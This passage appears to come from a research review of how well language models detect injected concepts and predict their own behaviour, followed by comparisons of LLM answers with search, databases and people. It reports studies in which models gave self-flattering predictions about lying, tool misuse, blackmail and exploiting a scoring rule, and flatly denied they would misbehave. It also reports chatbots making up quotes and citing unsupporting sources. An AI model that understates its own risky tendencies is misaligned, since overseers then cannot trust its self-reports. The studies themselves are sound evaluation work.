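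Small size doesn't fully explain Ferrara's result. Zou and colleagues tested models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters on a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in the text, or not at all, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Accuracy on injected runs is the share in which the model named the right position. Picking positions at random would give 10%.

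| Model | Named the right position | Named a position when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Zou and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately in preliminary runs. Their figures therefore measure performance under favorable conditions, not how often the models would notice an arbitrary change. Llama also raised many false alarms, which make its reports much less useful than its accuracy suggests. Ferrara calibrated the strength of his changes for only two of his eight models, which may explain part of the difference. Asking for a position may also be a more sensitive test than asking for "yes" or "no".

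### How a model comes to report an injection

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features, which they call gates, push the model to answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many other features, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". When the researchers injected concepts but returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Similarly, familiar names switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal.

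The model names the concept through largely separate calculations in later layers. This explains how it can detect an injection but name the wrong concept. Naming the right concept is also less impressive than it looks, because a pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" anyway.

The default "no" comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, training on sample replies alone did not eliminate false alarms, which disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

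Post-training also seems to hide some of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed an activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests, the model's detection rate at a low injection strength rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. Adding a single trained pattern to its activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar loss inside Qwen. When they read off the answer its intermediate layers favored after an injection, "yes" was close to 100%, but the last two or three layers sharply reduced that figure.

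Zou and colleagues traced another part of the process to attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which one. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position, the model usually reported that position. But Macar and colleagues found that removing whole attention layers hardly affected detection in Gemma. The results may differ because only Zou and colleagues' task required the model to carry a location forward.

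### Asking models how they would behave

A developer is more likely to ask whether a model would lie under pressure than whether it can detect an injected thought. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-reports of the first kind on 12 models: six small or mid-sized ones, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user's objections, exploiting a scoring rule, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

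Each evaluation measured how often the model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. The test of giving in to objections, for instance, measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user disagreed. The researchers then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. A high correlation between the predicted and actual rates would mean that the model could predict in which subjects it was more likely to give in, even if all its predictions were too low.

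The experimental conditions differed in how much the model was told and whose behavior it had to predict. The table shows the average correlations between these predictions and the tested model's actual behavior.

| Information given | Model's prediction about itself | Same model's prediction about AI agents in general | Average of other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
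| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Models could barely predict where their own behavior would vary when given only a description. They did better when given the exact questions, but the correlation was still only 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

The last two columns are needed to judge whether the 0.24 reflects modest self-knowledge, because a model could predict its own behavior moderately well without knowing anything specific about itself. Suppose most models give in more often on moral questions than on arithmetic, and a model has learned this from its training text. It should then do just as well when asked about AI agents in general, which is what Blandfort and Pawar found. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the general question was better, but there was no sign that asking the model about itself helped.

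The correlation between a model's predictions and its own behaviour was 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the behaviour of other models. If the predictions had come from introspection, they should have matched the model's own behaviour much better than that of other models.

Models may fail this test partly because they behave alike, which leaves little individual behavior to know about, but that can't explain every failure. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of the reliably measured variation that is specific to a model as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation possible given measurement error. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44, or 56%. The estimated share was about 4% for factual accuracy, since models mostly do badly on the same subjects, but as high as 97% in the airline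 tests.

In the airline tests, the averages also hide a difference between models' predictions about themselves and their predictions about AI agents in general. When models saw the exact opening situation, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for predictions about agents in general. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' predictions about themselves correlated with the same behavior about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21, and each correlation rested on only seven conditions. In the test of tool misuse, predictions about agents in general did better than models' predictions about themselves, at 0.43 compared with 0.06, mostly because models flatly denied that they would do anything wrong.

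Outside predictions based on measured behaviour were better still. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28 when predicting a model's behaviour from that model's results under other conditions, while the model itself scored 0.19 from the same results. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour gave 0.53.

On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three more advanced models than for the smaller ones, although the uncertainty was large enough to hide a modest improvement. Some of the advanced models never misbehaved in certain tests, and the researchers had to leave those results out because a correlation can't be calculated when the rate of misbehaviour doesn't vary. A model that denied it would ever misbehave in those tests would have been accurate, so the study provides little evidence about whether the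 best-behaved models' denials are true.

### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change the level of its answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description and by 9 points when they had the exact questions. They gave themselves higher rates for factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, so they were not just giving low numbers whenever the question was about them.

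This bias is separate from the weak correlation. A model that reports rates of 5%, 25% and 45% when the true rates are 20%, 40% and 60% has a perfect correlation and a bias of −15 points. The models had both problems. Their self-reports on tool misuse were 42 points too low on average, and most gave no useful indication of which situations were risky.

Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between the two kinds of question after they had seen the test results, so it needs confirmation. It still suggests that someone who has to rely on a model's prediction should ask what a capable AI agent would do, because that answer is about as accurate and less flattering. Measuring a similar model is better when possible.

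### Training models to describe themselves

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 hypothetical prompts, following Binder and colleagues' approach. They then tested how well the models predicted their own answers to single prompts and reported their own behavior across groups of situations.

| Model | Single answers predicted correctly, before → after | Correlation of self-reports with behavior, before → after |
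|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 40% of the time. The models learned to predict individual answers, but this hardly affected their knowledge of their general tendencies. The experiment does not settle the dispute between Binder and Song, because it did not include a second model trained on the same records.

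Training models on their own tendencies had a different problem, which was that it also changed how they behaved. Blandfort and Pawar measured how readily four models agreed in various categories and trained each on its own rates. All four became much better at predicting their rates in new categories, and DeepSeek's score rose from −0.17 to 0.72. But after training, Qwen2.5 72B's predictions correlated more closely with its old behavior (0.95) than with its new behavior (0.85). (Blandfort and Pawar call Llama the clearest case of a model that describes its former self, but their figures for it show the reverse.) The improvement did not carry over consistently to other kinds of behavior.

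### Rating an internal state from 0 to 9

Some researchers and companies ask a model to rate its own state with a number, for instance when assessing whether it might have welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes of the models' activations for four states, including wellbeing and interest. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 ten-turn conversations.

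The ratings were at most weakly related to the probes' readings from before the question. Where the two were clearly related, the earlier reading explained only 2% of the variation in the rating, compared with 14% for a reading taken just as the model began its answer. Asking for a rating shifted the reading a great deal, and so did asking about the length of the previous reply. A rating therefore mainly reflects the model's state while it is answering, rather than its state before the question, which is what the researcher wanted to know about.

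Shifting the activations along a probe's direction usually changed the rating as expected, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But a rating matched the probe for its own state better than the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, and larger models did no better. When a model rates its happiness at 7, it may be responding to something internal, but there is little reason to think it is responding to happiness in particular.

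### Reconciling the findings

Unlike an injected concept, a tendency to lie in 30% of a certain kind of situation may not be present in the model's activations when it answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate exists only in how the model would respond across many situations, so no single calculation contains it. If so, training can teach a model to connect its answer with information already present in its activations, but for a general tendency it can only teach a fact about one group of situations. This would explain why predictions of single answers improved so much while self-reports hardly improved.

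The experiments with planted preferences fit this explanation less easily, because the weights for washing machines also describe behavior across many choices. Unlike most habits, though, these weights form a simple rule that the model applies the same way every time. Atkinson and colleagues' results suggest that a model can report such a rule once it has stored it in the right place. A chatbot's tendency to give in to objections probably depends on many separate influences, which the chatbot may never combine into one rule.

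Models can also have information that their answers don't reflect. Where Ferrara's models had failed to report changes, probes he trained on the same activations detected them with an accuracy of 75% in one model and 96% in another. One Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence was lower after a change, with a discrimination of 65%. Together with Gemma's default "no", these findings suggest that the negative results on internal states partly reflect how models have learned to answer, which makes them weaker evidence that the models lack the information.

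To check whether the same is true of general tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar propose training a probe to predict a model's rates of behavior from its activations while it answers. If the probe succeeds, better prompts or training might get the model to report this information. If it fails, the model has no such information to report, and developers will have to measure the behavior directly.

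## Language models compared with search engines, databases and people

Most of the tests so far did not let the language model look anything up. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and Google puts a model's summary above its search results. Searching removes some errors and adds new ones. Whether people are better off using a model also depends on what they would otherwise use, such as an ordinary search, a database or a lawyer.

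### How retrieval changes the errors

A system with retrieval can give a bad answer because the search finds the wrong page or because the model misreads the right one. It can also give a correct answer but cite a page that doesn't support it.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues describe a legal research tool that was asked about Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, and returned a real but irrelevant case. The tool searches for text that resembles the question. It probably picked this court order because the order used the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff was called William Luther. The model then wrongly suggested that Judge Ellis had written the opinion, when Judge Brinkema had.

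A page can also match the question but be out of date or untrue. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that when the BBC asked Microsoft's Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was underway in Oxford, using a BBC article from 2006 as its source. Technology journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about a made-up hot dog championship in which he beat others in his field. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists. An ordinary search might have found the same post, but the reader would have seen that it came from Germain's own website.

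The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a republished New York Times article, gives the hot dog example and one of an answer that contradicted the page it linked to. Google's system linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as an inductee, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction.

A wrong citation attached to a correct answer is a harder error to notice because the answer itself is true. For example, a model might correctly say that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer misgrounded and count it as a hallucination. A reader who opens the link has to search again for a source that supports the answer.

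### A test of Google's AI Overviews

At the request of the New York Times, the startup Oumi entered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google twice. Gemini 2 wrote Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, in the first run in October 2025, and Gemini 3 wrote them in the second run in February 2026. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
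| Correct overviews that their sources did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |

The summaries became more accurate but harder to check. (Oumi's own figure for the bottom right corner is 39%.)

Oumi applied a stricter standard to support than to correctness, which makes the 56% easy to misread. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it made other claims that were wrong. It counted as fully supported only if the cited sources supported every claim in it, and they supported 67% of the individual claims. If each claim independently has a 67% chance of being supported, an overview with two claims is fully supported 45% of the time, and one with three claims 30% of the time. Many of the overviews that failed may have had good support for the answer but not for some extra detail. Longer overviews would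 also fail more often, even if each claim were just as likely to be supported.

Oumi's method may also have missed some support, because it compared each overview with the passages that Google's links pointed to, and Gemini may have used text from elsewhere on the page. Language models did the grading, and Oumi checked only a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews. Oumi offers tools for building this kind of grading model, so it had a commercial interest in finding a problem that such models could solve.

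Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The first objection is right, but Wei and colleagues estimated that only about 3% of the questions were faulty, which could account for up to a third of the 9% of answers that Oumi marked wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on the corrected version Google prefers are within about 3% of each other.

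The second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's creators kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Everyday searches are probably easier, so their error rate is probably lower. This also weakens the New York Times' estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate applies the 9% error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search were as hard as a SimpleQA question and produced an overview. But neither objection explains why support got worse, because Oumi used the same questions both times.

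Search improved accuracy. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 answered 28% of questions incorrectly without search, compared with 9% for the overviews. According to The Decoder, the overviews probably ran on a weaker version of Gemini 3, in which case search improved accuracy by more than this 19-point difference.

Oumi didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results, but in at least one case they would have. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI overview said there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but directly below it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding his death. Punwasi noticed the contradiction because he read past the overview.

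### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested AI assistants on questions about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

That 45% includes problems other than factual errors. Journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, with accuracy in 20% and with missing context in 14%. The sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no source at all. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. Sourcing explains most of that gap, because all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to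 22% of their answers.

Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would add. This may have caused some of the sourcing problems, because an assistant that couldn't find a suitable page might cite an unsuitable one. The broadcasters also have a stake in how chatbots use their work.

Many of the factual errors involved outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025 and Leo XIV succeeded him, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current pope. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Retrieval helps with recent events only if the search finds a recent page and the model uses it instead of relying on its training data. Answers about fast-moving stories were generally worse. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems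 in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently made up two quotes and reworded a third. The extractive systems of the 2010s could pick the wrong passage but couldn't misquote it, because they could only copy text.

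The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in a BBC test six months earlier.

Between those two tests, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first test and free ones in the second, so the products may have improved more than these figures show.

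In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors. If so, users can't judge an answer's accuracy by its appearance. But Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so people need to check both findings.

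### The same questions every day for ten weeks

A test with only one attempt per question can miss day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot answers a question incorrectly on two days out of ten, a single attempt has an 80% chance of getting a correct answer.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact reports that the models answered many questions accurately and never repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones, but that some answers were out of date and some changed from one day to the next.

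TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, gives examples:

- On the question of when England last won a major football trophy, several models gave 2025 on some days, when the women's team won the European Championship, and 2022 on others.
- On September 15, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
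- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 a week as the current payment to asylum seekers, a rate that had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.
- On August 4, Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026. It had taken the total up to August 1, which was 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The remainder still included the arrivals on August 1.

The football question is arguably ambiguous, since some people who ask it mean the men's team, which last won in 1966. But 2022 is wrong on either reading. The error in the small-boats answer would be hard to catch even for someone who checked the sources, because both figures Gemini started from were correct.

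Full Fact also found that several models presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. They could have asked where the user lived or listed the differences instead.

Full Fact chose the 22 questions itself, so the benchmark is better evidence of the kinds of errors chatbots make than of how often they make them. In a separate trial with fake images and false claims, Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it published its own articles on the subject. A model may therefore not find or use a correct page even when one is on the web.

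The British consumer group Which? tested whether chatbots would correct a false assumption about personal finance. Its question gave the annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000, when the limit is £20,000. TechRound reports that ChatGPT and Copilot gave confident advice without correcting the figure, which could have led someone to break the tax rules.

### Legal research tools against GPT-4 and lawyers

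Legal research companies responded to cases such as *Mata v. Avianca* by promoting tools that retrieve real cases before they answer. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of these tools with 202 questions they had publicly registered beforehand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and calculated the hallucination rate as a share of all questions. They classified refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

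| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | over one in six |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | one in three |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over one in six |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool all hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered from memory. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a collection of articles by the company's own lawyers, and it often gave no answer. Among complete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinations, compared with nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's and Westlaw's. Magesh and colleagues found that when Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

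Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each claim independently has a 96% chance of being right. An answer with five claims then has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with eight has a 28% chance. Length could explain much of the difference in error rates between the two tools, though probably not all of it.

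The tools mostly cited real cases but misreported them. Westlaw attributed a rule to *Robers v. U.S.* when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law while citing the decision that overruled it. A lawyer can find out with one search that a case doesn't exist, but has to read the case to catch these errors.

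Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to overruled cases after the model had written the answer. If so, the claims most likely to be false were even harder to check, because their sources were hidden.

The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise, which GPT-4 had handled badly in Dahl and colleagues' study. The scoring raised their accuracy here, because a reply that only said it had found no relevant sources also counted as correct on these questions and no others.

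These results are for 2024 products, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. A newer study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), gave 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of one another. Alexi said in a Business Wire press release that its tool was 80% accurate and the lawyers were 71% accurate.

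ChatGPT's score suggests that these specialist tools had only a small advantage over a general chatbot by late 2025. That may not be true of the best-known products, because the test included none of the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. The lawyers scored 71%, so a tool that gets a fifth of legal questions wrong may still be more accurate than the person using it.

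### Medical advice with and without a user

Tests usually give a model a complete question, but people who feel ill have to decide which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

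Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full text of the scenarios, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one a little under half the time.

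The conversations show where the information got lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

| | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Out of 100 cases, the models could name a relevant condition in about 95. They named one to the user in about 69, and the user repeated one in about 34. The drop was larger when users read the replies than when they described their symptoms.

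Part of the difficulty was that a model typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were relevant. Of the conditions users gave in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The models correctly told one user to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

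Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while people who used it for the matching scenario scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

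The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do better when given the full scenario, but the tested models already had little room to improve at naming conditions. To help users more, a model would have to ask about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and make clear which of its suggestions matters most. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real symptoms might describe them more fully or be too frightened to do so.

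### Questions turned into SQL

Language models have also revived the database interface that takes questions in ordinary language. The model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database runs the query. LUNAR divided the work the same way. The figures come from the database rather than the model's memory, but the model can still write the wrong query.

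In *Can LLM Already Serve as a Database Interface?*, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models write database queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as a reference query. GPT-4's queries were correct about 55% of the time, compared with about 93% for people. Later systems have done much better.

Better models don't remove the ambiguity in the questions. Suppose a company's records show that Ann placed one order for $900 and Ben placed ten orders for $80 each. A manager asks, "Who is our best customer?" One reasonable query is

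`SELECT customer FROM orders GROUP BY customer ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC LIMIT 1`

which returns Ann, because she spent the most. If the model writes `COUNT(*)` in place of `SUM(amount)`, the query returns Ben, who ordered most often. Both queries run without an error message. A test with a single reference query would mark one of these answers wrong, much as "Leicester City" counted as wrong for the richest club in the championship.

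A manager who sees only a name as the answer can't tell which meaning of the question the model chose. The query shows the chosen meaning, as BASEBALL's specification list did, but the manager would need to know SQL to read it. The model can explain the query in English, but that explanation is new text and might not match the query.

Missing data cause the same problem here as in the older interfaces. SQL marks a missing value as NULL and leaves it out of an average. If two rock samples contain 20% and 30% silicon and nobody has tested a third, the average is 25%, with no sign that a value is missing. A careful system would run a second query to count the missing values and report that count with the answer.

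### People's confidence and their reasons

People are often too sure of their answers as well. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked participants for the odds that their answers to general-knowledge questions were right. Participants were frequently wrong even when they gave very high odds of being right. The volunteer who took ConfidenceBench did much better, but one person with internet access isn't representative of people in general.

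Readers also have to judge how far to trust any source they consult, and they tend to trust language models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate.

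In a BBC survey that the EBU cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report's finding that people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or assume the system's judgment is better than their own. One participant in the Oxford medical trial explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

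People can give reasons for their answers, but those reasons may be wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When they explained their choice, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

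The stocking experiment resembles the planted-hint tests of language models, but we can't use the results to judge whether people or models explain themselves better, because a stocking's position in a row and a leaked answer key are very different influences. The stockings were also identical, so the shoppers had no good reason to give for their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by citing whatever cause seems plausible, and that an observer would guess the same one. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar when language models predicted their own behavior. But Nisbett and Wilson's claim was about the causes of behavior. They accepted that people know things about themselves that an observer doesn't, such as what they are paying attention to or what they plan to do.

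### Six sources of answers compared

The table describes what is typical of each source, and a well-designed system can do better. "Person" means someone with relevant training.

| | Response to ambiguity | Response to missing knowledge | Quality of self-report | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database interface | Rejects the question or picks one reading; some versions offer a choice | Often a misleading "no", an empty result or a total that leaves records out | Accurate if it displays the query that it ran | Easy for someone who can read the query, but missing records are hard to notice |
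| Expert system | Asks for the particular facts that its rules need | Gives advice from the rules it has, without a warning that others are missing | Names the rules it used, but not the reasons behind them | The rules are readable, but judging them takes a specialist |
| Document extraction | Returns the best-scoring phrase without asking | Early systems often copied a wrong phrase; later ones learned to decline on familiar kinds of questions | Can give useful confidence scores, as Watson did, if developers fit them to past results | Easy if the passage appears beside the answer; a refusal is hard to check |
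| Language model alone | Usually picks one reading and rarely asks | Invents an answer or declines, depending heavily on the model | Confidence is informative in the best models; explanations leave out influences, and predictions of its own behavior are poor | Hard, because there is no source to open |
| Language model with search | Usually picks one reading, even when the rules differ by place | Rarely declines, and may rely on an old or irrelevant page | As for the model alone; citations may not support the claims beside them | Easier than without search, but the reader has to open each page and compare it with the claim |
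| Person | Can ask follow-up questions, as doctors do | Can say "I don't know" or refer the question to someone else, but may guess | Often overconfident; knows their own plans, but may be mistaken about causes | Can supply sources and answer objections, but a second opinion takes time and money |
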